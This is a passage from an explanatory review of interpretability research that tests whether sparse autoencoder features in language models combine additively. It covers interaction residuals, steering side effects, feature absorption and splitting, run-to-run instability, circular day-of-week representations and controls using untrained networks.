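The main experiments used Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The six behaviours included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, recalling a fact and comparing two numbers. Including smaller models and additional layers, there were 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. The median residual was above zero in all 57, but that alone is weak evidence of interaction, because the residual cannot be negative and would be exactly zero only if the rest of the model responded linearly to the changes. The size of the residual is more informative. At the main layer of each of the three larger models, the medians lay between 0.015 and 0.082, so an additive formula explained roughly 92 to 98 per cent of the variation.

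Ma and colleagues tested whether the choice of parts mattered by replacing the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them. Each set of mixtures is a rotation of the original contributions that spans the same directions and has the same total. The altered activation vectors also have the same average and the same spread in every direction as they do with the original contributions, so the comparison is not biased against the mixtures by larger changes to the activations.

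The dictionary features had a lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, but the gap varied widely. The table shows some of the largest and smallest gaps. Its last column gives the share of prompts on which the features had a lower residual than the median of eight random rotations.

| Model and behaviour | Dictionary features | Random rotations | Prompts favouring the features |
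|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject–verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Llama, copying a name | 0.0593 | 0.1661 | 99% |
| Gemma, identifying who receives something | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

This is good evidence that additivity depends on the decomposition, as Wimsatt would expect, and that dictionary features are usually more additive than arbitrary parts. It does not show that they are more additive than neurons, because Ma and colleagues never tested neurons. The Mistral autoencoders, for example, describe the vectors passed between layers, which have no neurons. A fair comparison would require training a dictionary on a layer of neurons, then removing subsets of features and subsets of neurons from that same layer. Random rotations are a much weaker baseline, since nobody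 proposes them as an explanation of a network.

Ma and colleagues then added a separate term to the formula for each of the 120 pairs. They measured how well each version ranked unseen subsets by their effect, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The average score rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959, and the score improved in every combination. The same number of terms for randomly chosen triples did worse than the pair terms in every combination, so the gain did not come merely from having more constants to fit.

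The additive formula was already good at ranking subsets, but an investigator may care more about picking the best one. On average, the subset picked by the additive formula fell short of the best by 2.7 per cent of the range between the best and worst subsets. Adding the pairs to the formula reduced this shortfall to 0.5 per cent.

### Depth, reconstruction and the limits of the measure

Effects were less additive in early layers. In nine comparisons covering three behaviours in the main models, the median residuals at the earliest layers tested were between 0.11 and 0.28. They fell towards the later layers in eight of the nine. For name copying in Mistral, for example, the residual fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256.

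The residuals of the random rotations also fell at later layers in eight of the nine comparisons, so the fall for dictionary features does not by itself show that later features are better parts. Less computation remains after a late layer, so features can interact less, whichever parts are used. In all 33 comparisons at individual layers, the dictionary features still had lower residuals than the rotations.

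If the output depends linearly on the activation vector over the range tested, SAR₁ is zero for any choice of parts, even a meaningless one. A low residual therefore cannot show that the dictionary's features are the ones the network uses. Comparing the dictionary with rotations helps because the rest of the model is the same for both.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that effects add, either. Ma and colleagues compared six autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 3 1B. On prompts with a higher residual (SAR₁), the additive formula more often predicted a decrease in the measured behaviour when it increased, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43. Reconstruction error was barely correlated with these mistakes (−0.11 to −0.01). The correlation with SAR₁ is partly expected, because SAR₁ and the mistakes are both calculated from the same additive predictions. But the near-zero correlations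 imply that choosing the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error would not have made joint effects easier to predict.

The experiments also change only one token position at one layer, and they leave less active features in place. Features at different layers or token positions could interact in ways the experiments don't test. Increasing the selected features from 6 to 20 in Gemma 3 1B raised the residual from 0.021 to 0.032 for name copying and from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers. Both residuals might rise further if the set included every active feature.

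### The same feature on different prompts

The constants in the additive formula change from prompt to prompt, so a feature's effect can add to the effects of other features on each prompt and still differ between prompts. Suppose a feature helps the model copy an earlier word. It might raise the score of "apple" by 2 on one prompt and the score of "car" by 2 on another. Even if it doesn't interact with other dictionary features on either prompt, its effect isn't a fixed change in the scores.

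Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for such differences in Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same feature in many contexts, recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, and checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction. Some features helped control which country the model associates with a city. Others were active on nearly every example of a task that depends on the prompt, such as copying a word, applying an invented rule or translating from examples.

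Very few features had a fixed effect. Of 10,632 features from the city task with enough data, 25 consistently changed the scores in one direction. About 19 per cent had effects with some simpler structure, usually a mixture of a few directions. Of 239 features from the tasks that depended on the prompt, three had effects in a consistent direction and three more had effects confined to a few directions.

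These features mattered for the model's performance. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in a list and give the label paired with them in earlier examples. Removing nine features together reduced its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

There is good evidence that fixed directions are rare in this model, but it is less clear what the other features do. More than half of the features in each group fitted none of the categories, not even the one for widely scattered effects. Hoang and colleagues studied only one layer of one model, and their categories depend on thresholds they chose. They also compared changes across the whole vocabulary, so a feature could affect the few tokens of interest consistently and still not count as a fixed direction because its effects on thousands of other tokens varied.

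Adding a feature's direction gives similar results. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) did this for 300 features in each of four models. Duan measured the cosine similarity between the change in output scores in each context and the average change. In follow-up tests on selected features, the average similarity (ignoring signs) was between 0.80 and 0.88 in Pythia 70M, between 0.54 and 0.61 in GPT-2 small, and about 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models are hard to compare on these figures because Duan used the same steering strength in all four. The average activation vector is much longer in some models than in others, so the same step disturbs them to different degrees.

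One might expect small steps to avoid the problem. For a small step of size α along a feature's direction d, the change in the output scores is approximately

α J(h) d,

where h is the activation vector and J(h) is a table of how sensitive each score is to each coordinate of h. Duan uses this approximation to motivate the study. It implies that the effects of two small steps add, because J(h)(d₁ + d₂) = J(h)d₁ + J(h)d₂. But J depends on h, which differs between prompts. Making the steps smaller therefore makes effects more additive within a context without making them the same across contexts.

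### Side effects of steering

Duan also steered the model with one feature at a time, counted how many features at a later layer changed noticeably, and divided that count by the size of the effect on the output. Duan wanted to predict these side effects without running the intervention. In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor of the raw count was how similar a feature's direction was to those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, with a correlation of 0.47. Interference between overlapping directions would produce such a correlation.

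The same rule did not work in every model. In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor of the count was how strongly a feature's direction affects the output scores, ignoring the layers in between. Duan then combined several statistics to predict which features would steer cleanly, and tested the best and worst candidates on new text. In GPT-2 small, the best candidates had more consistent effects and fewer side effects (3.5 changed features per unit of effect, compared with 4.0 for the worst), though the difference in side effects was not significant under the strictest statistical correction. Only consistency improved in Pythia, and only side effects improved in Llama. Gemma had a very small reduction in side effects, which may be partly explained by differences in effect size.

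Such tests help in choosing a feature to steer with, but they provide little evidence about how features combine. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found that steering with more of the highest-ranked features improved results quickly at first, but then results levelled off or got worse. Replacing half of the top 100 features with randomly chosen lower-ranked ones sometimes worked better than using the full top 100. Interactions between features could explain these results, but they could also occur if effects added perfectly and some highly ranked features were harmful on their own.

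Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each at a different layer. For each combination, they recorded the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. The additive formula did much worse than in the removal experiments, with a residual of 0.64 and a ranking score of 0.5874. Adding pair terms lowered the residual to 0.39 and raised the ranking score to 0.7790. Results varied widely by subject. The additive residual was 0.22 for engineering and 0.92 for chemistry, and adding pair terms made the ranking slightly or moderately worse in four of the 14 subjects.

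This could happen even if steering doesn't make features interact more strongly inside the model, because accuracy changes only when a different answer gets the highest score. Suppose the correct answer trails by 1.5 points and each of two directions raises its score by 1. Neither direction alone changes the answer, but together they do. The effects on the score add exactly, while the effects on accuracy have the pattern in the third row of the earlier table, with a residual of 0.33. Averaging over 1,400 questions should smooth out some of this, but probably not all. Measuring the answers' scores as well would show how much of the residual comes from using accuracy.

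### Natural strengths and large steps

Effects might add when changes stay close to a model's ordinary activations but not when changes are large. The second row of that table comes from the formula g = 2a + b + ab, where a and b are the strengths of the two features and equal 1 when the features are present. If we halve each feature's strength instead of removing it, the responses are 1.75, 3, 2.5 and 4. Δ falls from 1 to 0.25, and SAR₁ falls from 0.029 to about 0.006. Halving the changes roughly halves the single effects but quarters the interaction, because the interaction comes from the product ab.

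Ma and colleagues found the same tendency in language models. When they subtracted half of each selected contribution instead of all of it, the residual fell in eight of nine combinations of model and behaviour.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied much larger changes, mainly in Qwen3 1.7B. Judging by the texts that activate them, three of the model's dictionary features seemed to concern the philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder at the cosmos. Their directions were nearly orthogonal. Subtracting 500 times any one of these directions left the model able to write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. Subtracting all three at once preserved the grammar of these texts but replaced their content with placeholders.

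Pushing along three features at once changes the activation vector more than pushing along one, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested random directions that changed the vector's length and direction by about as much as the joint push. By a strict test, placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 completions with the three features, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The damage therefore depended on the directions and not just on the size of the push. Random pushes also did some harm, reducing the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

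The joint push had a length of about 955, while the activation vectors themselves had an average length of about 840 as the model wrote its answer. Changes this large are far outside the normal range. Subtracting a direction is also different from removing a feature. A soup recipe presumably activates the philosophy feature weakly or not at all, so subtracting 500 times that feature's direction gives the feature a large negative value, and the autoencoder never assigns negative values to features.

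The effects of large steps along a single direction can also fail to add up. If they did add up, doubling the step would double the change. Without steering, the model disclaimed being a person in 87.5 per cent of its answers to questions about itself. Strengthening the disclaimer feature should have raised this rate, but it fell to zero at a strength of 1,000. At 500, the model often wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner change of voice in Gemma 2 2B, where a similar feature at a strength of −200 replaced disclaimers with statements about what "we" do.

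These results support the idea that additivity breaks down under large interventions, but additivity is also unreliable at natural strengths. The residuals of 0.11 to 0.28 in early layers came from removing features that were already active, without pushing any of them beyond its normal range. The steering experiment with the residual of 0.64 used multipliers between 0.34 and 1.12. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average vector length of about 35 in a version of the same Llama model, so each push was small unless the feature directions were unusually long.

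A better test would start with active features at their natural strengths, increase the changes step by step at a fixed layer, and measure SAR₁ on output scores at each step. Ma and colleagues compared only two sizes of removal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength widely but measured the style and coherence of the text rather than output scores. Neither study shows how far activations can move from their natural values before the sum of the features' individual effects stops being a useful prediction.

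## Can dictionary features be exchanged, split and put back together?

Besides requiring that parts don't interact, Wimsatt's conditions say what should happen when one adds parts, exchanges them, or takes the system apart and reassembles it. Researchers have tried all three with dictionary features, though usually for reasons other than testing these conditions. A failure may mean that the network doesn't store its information in separable pieces, or that the dictionary divides the information in the wrong places. Training the dictionary better can fix only the second problem.

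### Splitting as the dictionary grows

A larger dictionary usually reconstructs activation vectors more accurately, but it also contains different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite an example of feature splitting from Anthropic's 2023 work. One feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text.

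Splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Combining the two gives the general feature. Size scaling fails on a strict reading, because the larger dictionary has different kinds of features, but these narrower features together hold the same information.

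### Feature absorption

The same team found a more troublesome case in a dictionary of about 16,000 features. One feature was active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". A second feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead.

Chanin and colleagues tested which dictionary feature the model used to identify a word's first letter. They prompted the model to spell, removed one feature at a time, and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the others. For the word "short", removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. They had also trained a linear classifier on the raw activation vectors to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature's direction overlapped with it only about a fifth as much as the main S feature's did, but the "short" feature was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed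 a similar amount along that direction. After they subtracted the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect, which showed that the "short" feature had absorbed part of the more general S feature.

A small example shows why the sparsity penalty favours this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and the token "short" along orthogonal directions s and t, each of length 1. The token "sun" produces s (ignoring its other features), and "short" produces s + t, because it also starts with S. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both vectors perfectly. The first has the directions s and t. The second has s and (s + t)/√2, which also has length 1.

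| Token | Activity in the first dictionary | Penalty | Activity in the second dictionary | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | S feature at 1 | λ | S feature at 1 | λ |
| "short" | S feature at 1, "short" feature at 1 | 2λ | "short" feature at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

With λ = 0.2, absorption lowers the loss on "short" from 0.4 to 0.28 and leaves the loss on "sun" unchanged. The encoder can keep the S feature inactive on "short" by taking the dot product with s − t, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another feature.

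Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with four features along orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second occurred only with the first, the autoencoder learned one unit for "first but not second" and another for the two combined. The data had far more dimensions than features, so superposition can't have caused the failure. In Gemma, too, the first letter of "short" could be recovered from the raw vector with the linear classifier. Absorption therefore seems to arise in the dictionary rather than in the network.

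Absorption breaks size scaling more seriously than splitting does, because adding a part for "short" changes what an existing part responds to. Anyone using the S feature as a detector would miss cases without warning. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their rates are too low because they counted only cases in which the general feature was wholly inactive and a single other feature replaced it. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the measure to partial absorption and to absorption by several features.

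Better training has reduced the problem a great deal. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the features in a fixed order and required the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536. The errors of all five reconstructions count towards the loss. In the example above, if the smallest group contains the S feature but not the "short" feature, its squared error on "short" is 2 when the S feature is inactive, because it misses the whole of s + t, and only 1 when the S feature is active. This difference far outweighs the 0.12 reduction in the penalty from leaving the S feature inactive.

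In Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 features active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for a comparable TopK dictionary. The Matryoshka dictionary needed an average of one feature per first letter, compared with three for the TopK dictionary. However, it explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72 and took about 50 per cent longer to train. These figures come from a single spelling task, and two features in the same group could presumably still merge. But changing only the loss removed about nine tenths of the absorption, which is good evidence that the usual loss causes it.

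### Moving features between dictionaries of different sizes

Intersubstitution only involves exchanging a part for an equivalent one, so to test it we first have to establish which dictionary features are equivalent. Leask and colleagues compared features by the cosine similarity of their directions. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on activation vectors from one layer of GPT-2 small, then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

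Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (about 43 per cent) had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary with a similarity of at least 0.7. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours there had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding such features to the smallest dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it was missing some information rather than just describing it more coarsely.

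Adding the remaining features tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information. If both dictionaries have a feature for French and a passage contains French at strength 5, the combined dictionary counts it twice and reconstructs a strength of 10. Leask and colleagues therefore replaced the old counterparts with the new features. Using these exchanges and the additions described above, they moved step by step from the dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288, and the reconstruction improved on average at each stage.

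So some dictionary features are exchangeable, but often only in groups. Sometimes two finer features replace one, and sometimes a new feature resembles several old ones and seems to combine them. Wimsatt's condition requires the same number of parts on both sides of an exchange, and these exchanges often don't meet it. The criterion for equivalence is also loose, since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. The mismatch comes from the dictionaries, because the researchers changed only the dictionary size and not the network.

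### Retraining from a different random start

Differences between two dictionaries of the same size are more worrying. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair the features one to one, maximizing the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

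Two training runs shared only 42 per cent of their features. Across nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, two runs shared 30 per cent. Larger dictionaries generally had a smaller proportion of features in common, so increasing the size does not make the runs converge on one list.

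Some of the features that appeared in only one run were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to word fragments and had almost nothing in common with it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The average feature reappeared in three quarters of the runs. That is much higher than 42 per cent, but these dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions.

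The unstable features also mattered less. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Removing stable features still did far more harm to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features tended to track surface patterns such as punctuation or parts of words.

The unstable features of one dictionary, however, occupied much the same region of activation space as those of another, and this region had fewer effective dimensions than the one occupied by stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and another twenty lay in a single plane. The eighty reappeared in almost every run and the twenty only about a quarter of the time, but the plane containing the twenty was much more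 consistent across runs than chance would predict. A plane has many sets of directions that reconstruct its vectors about equally well, and each run produces a different set.

This resembles the case of genes and chromosomes. Single features from such a region are not exchangeable between runs, but the region as a whole may be. On this account, the region is a property of the network, while the particular directions within it come from the dictionary. When the team trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features nearly disappeared, so stability seems to depend on something the network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues note that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

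In a comparison on one layer of GPT-2, the type of autoencoder made a large difference. Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features.

| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
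| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older ReLU design is by far the most reproducible but reconstructs least well. Longer training improves reproducibility only up to a point. With TopK, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the trade-off between reproducibility and reconstruction by pooling the features of several runs, discarding near-duplicates, keeping those that reappeared most often and training the result briefly. This dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, but building it takes several training runs. A feature that appears in every run could also still be an artefact common to all of them. Absorption, for instance, comes from the loss, so changing the random seed would not necessarily expose it.

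### Putting the activation vector back together

Reaggregation holds trivially for the reconstructed vector, since the decoder only adds features together. A harder test is to split the original vector into dictionary features, rebuild it from them, and let the model continue from the result. Leask and colleagues did this for their GPT-2 dictionaries, which had between 35 and 44 features active on a typical token. The table shows the share of the model's performance that each reconstruction preserved. A score of 100 per cent means the model predicts text as well as with the original vectors, and 0 per cent means it does as badly as when they are replaced with zeros (or, in the last column, average values).

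| Dictionary size | Squared error of the reconstruction | Performance preserved, compared with zeros | Performance preserved, compared with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

These percentages overstate how well the dictionaries work, because they are measured against replacing a whole layer's vectors with zeros, which raises the loss enormously. If it raised the loss from 3 to 10, a dictionary that recovered 98 per cent of the increase would still leave the loss at 3.14, and that difference matters because language models improve by small steps in loss. Adding features also brings diminishing gains, since doubling the dictionary from 49,152 to 98,304 features recovered only another 0.2 percentage points.

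The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct is partly predictable. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict this error from the original activation vector with a linear formula. They fitted it to 150,000 vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the dictionary, the formula explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error. A similar formula explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in the error's size. Large and small dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

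Engels and colleagues then separated the part of the error that the linear formula predicts from the remainder. In the middle layers they examined, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features a larger dictionary would learn. The remainder stayed roughly constant when the number of active features was held fixed. If this continues, wider dictionaries alone will not remove it. The remainder also raised the model's loss by about as much as its size would imply.

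The source of this persistent part is unclear. New dictionaries trained on it reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable features, as one would expect if the network holds some information in a form other than a sparse sum of directions. Some of it may also come from encoders assigning the wrong strengths to features, though searching for better strengths reduced it only very slightly. Predicting it from the dictionary outputs of earlier parts of the model reduced it more, so at least some of it is recoverable structure and not noise.

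### Dictionaries trained on dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether a single dictionary feature can be split into smaller ones. They treated the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary as if they were activation vectors and trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on them. The second autoencoder used an average of four features to describe each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

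Given descriptions of a feature's smaller components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The components also resembled the features of small dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2. But the components together explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein feature is not simply the sum of its six components.

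The sparsity penalty may explain such compounds by the same arithmetic as absorption. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary with six features can represent a blue square by activating two of them, at a total strength of 2. A dictionary with nine features can give each combination its own feature and activate only one, at a strength of 1.41. The dictionary creates the compound in this case, since we assumed that the network represents colour and shape separately. This is less clear for Einstein, because a network could well have a direction specific to him as well as directions for what he shares with other people. Feature directions overlap less in Matryoshka dictionaries, which Bussmann and colleagues take as a sign that these dictionaries contain fewer compounds.

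### Adding an adjective

A more direct test keeps the dictionary fixed and varies the text. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should mostly remain active when "yellow" comes before it. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) built 200 sequences that put one to five adjectives before a noun in the sentence "This is a …". They recorded which dictionary features were active on the noun. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the features active on the bare noun became inactive, and the share rose as they added adjectives. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

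On artificial data that Bolik and colleagues made by adding known directions, sufficiently wide autoencoders came close to giving a combination the features of both its parts, so the method does not always fail. A TopK autoencoder can't do this fully, since each new active feature has to displace an old one. Matryoshka dictionaries had much the same results as the others, though they should have lost fewer features if the cause were absorption, in which a specific feature for yellow shovels would replace the general one. Bolik and colleagues also think that interference between overlapping directions is too weak to account for losses of this size. No one has yet shown that a change in training prevents them.

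Some of the loss may be less dramatic than it sounds, because the test records only whether a feature is active. A feature that drops from just above its threshold to just below it counts as lost. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, and about 80 per cent of these were now close to zero on the noun rather than strongly negative. Arguably, the network also ought to drop some features. A feature that was active because "shovel" followed "a" no longer applies when "shovel" follows "yellow". To find out whether the dictionary or the network is responsible, one could train a linear classifier to detect shovels from the raw vectors, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters, and check whether it still detects them when the adjective is added.

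### Days of the week

Some information may have no one-dimensional parts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months of the year around another. The paper's interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circles to calculate with days and months, for example to count forward past the end of the week.

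They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, and dog breeds are an example of the second. A circle can't be split in either way. Knowing one coordinate of a point on a circle leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent, and most points have two nonzero coordinates whichever axes one chooses, so the parts occur together.

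A sparse autoencoder nevertheless tends to split the circle into a separate feature for each day. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). If the dictionary had only the two axes, it would need two active features for Tuesday, with a total strength of 1.40. With a separate direction for Tuesday, it needs one feature at strength 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven features, even though two dimensions are enough to represent the circle. Each feature is easy to interpret, but a list of their names doesn't show that Tuesday is between Monday and Wednesday. The angles between their directions do, since neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and days three steps apart have one of −0.90.

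Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping dictionary features with similar directions and reconstructing the activation vectors from one group at a time. This reassembles the circles after training but does not stop the dictionary from splitting them, and it works only if all the features for a circle are placed in the same group. If Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday end up in one group and the other days in another, neither group contains the whole cycle.

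Such features might also explain some of the disagreement between training runs, as Paulo and Belrose suggest. GPT-2 also arranges the years of the twentieth century around a circle. A dictionary with ten features for these years could divide the century at 1910, 1920 and so on, or equally well at 1905, 1915 and so on, and a different random initialization might be enough to change which division it learns.

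## Is the additivity found in the network or imposed by the method?

If a dictionary can divide the same century in several equally good ways, its divisions may come more from the method than from the network. A sparse autoencoder always represents an activation as a sum of a few features, because its decoder can only add features together. Finding such features is therefore no evidence that the network uses them. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every activation vector in its training data. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active feature, but we would learn nothing about the network beyond what we could learn from the vectors themselves.

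Real dictionaries are much smaller than their training data, so they must capture some kind of regularity. This could come from what the network has learned, from the text it processes, or from the autoencoder.

### How a sum can mislead

Wimsatt warns that when investigators adjust the parts to fit his conditions for aggregativity, the conditions often hold only in special circumstances, and the investigators later forget this restriction.

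Levins's two fitness formulas, one that averages over environments and one that multiplies, show how a derivation can hide a qualification. To derive the multiplying formula, Levins assumed that an organism's fitness in an environment depends only on that environment and not on earlier ones. If that were strictly true, one could reorder the environments at will, and the two formulas would have to agree, but they don't. The averaging formula needs only the weaker assumption that one can reorder the environments as long as every stretch long enough to affect the organism still contains a representative mixture.

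Whether an average describes an environment well depends on the organism. Wimsatt imagines a checkerboard with air at 50°C above the black squares and 0°C above the white ones, and a fruit fly and a water buffalo that both do best at about 25°C. If the squares are 10 metres wide, the buffalo is large enough to average out the temperatures as it walks, but the fly dies or suffers badly before it can cross a square. The board is the same for both animals, and you can't tell from the averaging formula that it works only for the buffalo.

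The same caution applies to the decoder's equation, because it leaves out the reconstruction error, the later layers and the dependence on dictionary size and random seed. Researchers usually report these qualifications when they publish a dictionary, but it is easy to drop them later and speak of "the model's features".

### Networks that have learned nothing

Applying the method to an untrained network can help show what the method itself contributes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder and used them to judge which highlighted tokens had activated a feature. At the largest model size, the descriptions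 worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. The trained network had a clearer advantage at the smallest size.

The method does not find interpretable features in everything, though. In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with new noise at each occurrence. The descriptions then did little better than chance. In the networks with random weights, each token had a fixed input vector, so the activations did carry information about the token.

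A short calculation shows how such information can survive random weights. Suppose the inputs are sparse sums x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random linear layer W turns x into

Wx = (WD)z.

The strengths in z are unchanged and only the directions are different, so the output is still a sparse sum. Random layers with a nonlinearity may even create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed dense noise through an untrained two-layer network, autoencoders could describe the output almost as sparsely as they could when the inputs were sparse.

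These results rule out treating a high interpretability score as evidence of learned computation. They do not show that features from trained networks are illusory, and Heap and colleagues don't claim this. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, while features from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Two other findings also suggest that trained networks contain something more. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features nearly disappear in a random GPT-2. In a chess experiment that Heap and colleagues cite, Karvonen and colleagues extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, may not already be sparse in the input.

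### Random directions in the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary instead. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and fixed, and training sets only when they are used. In the frozen-encoder version, each feature's activity is computed from fixed random weights, and training sets the thresholds and the decoder directions. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, each decoder direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

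The table shows results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the editing test, the experimenters copy some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model's output place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the language.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing facts |
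|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the restricted dictionaries match the trained ones, which is somewhat overstated. No single restricted dictionary comes close on every measure. Across two models and three layers, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better at detection in 21 and at editing in 20.

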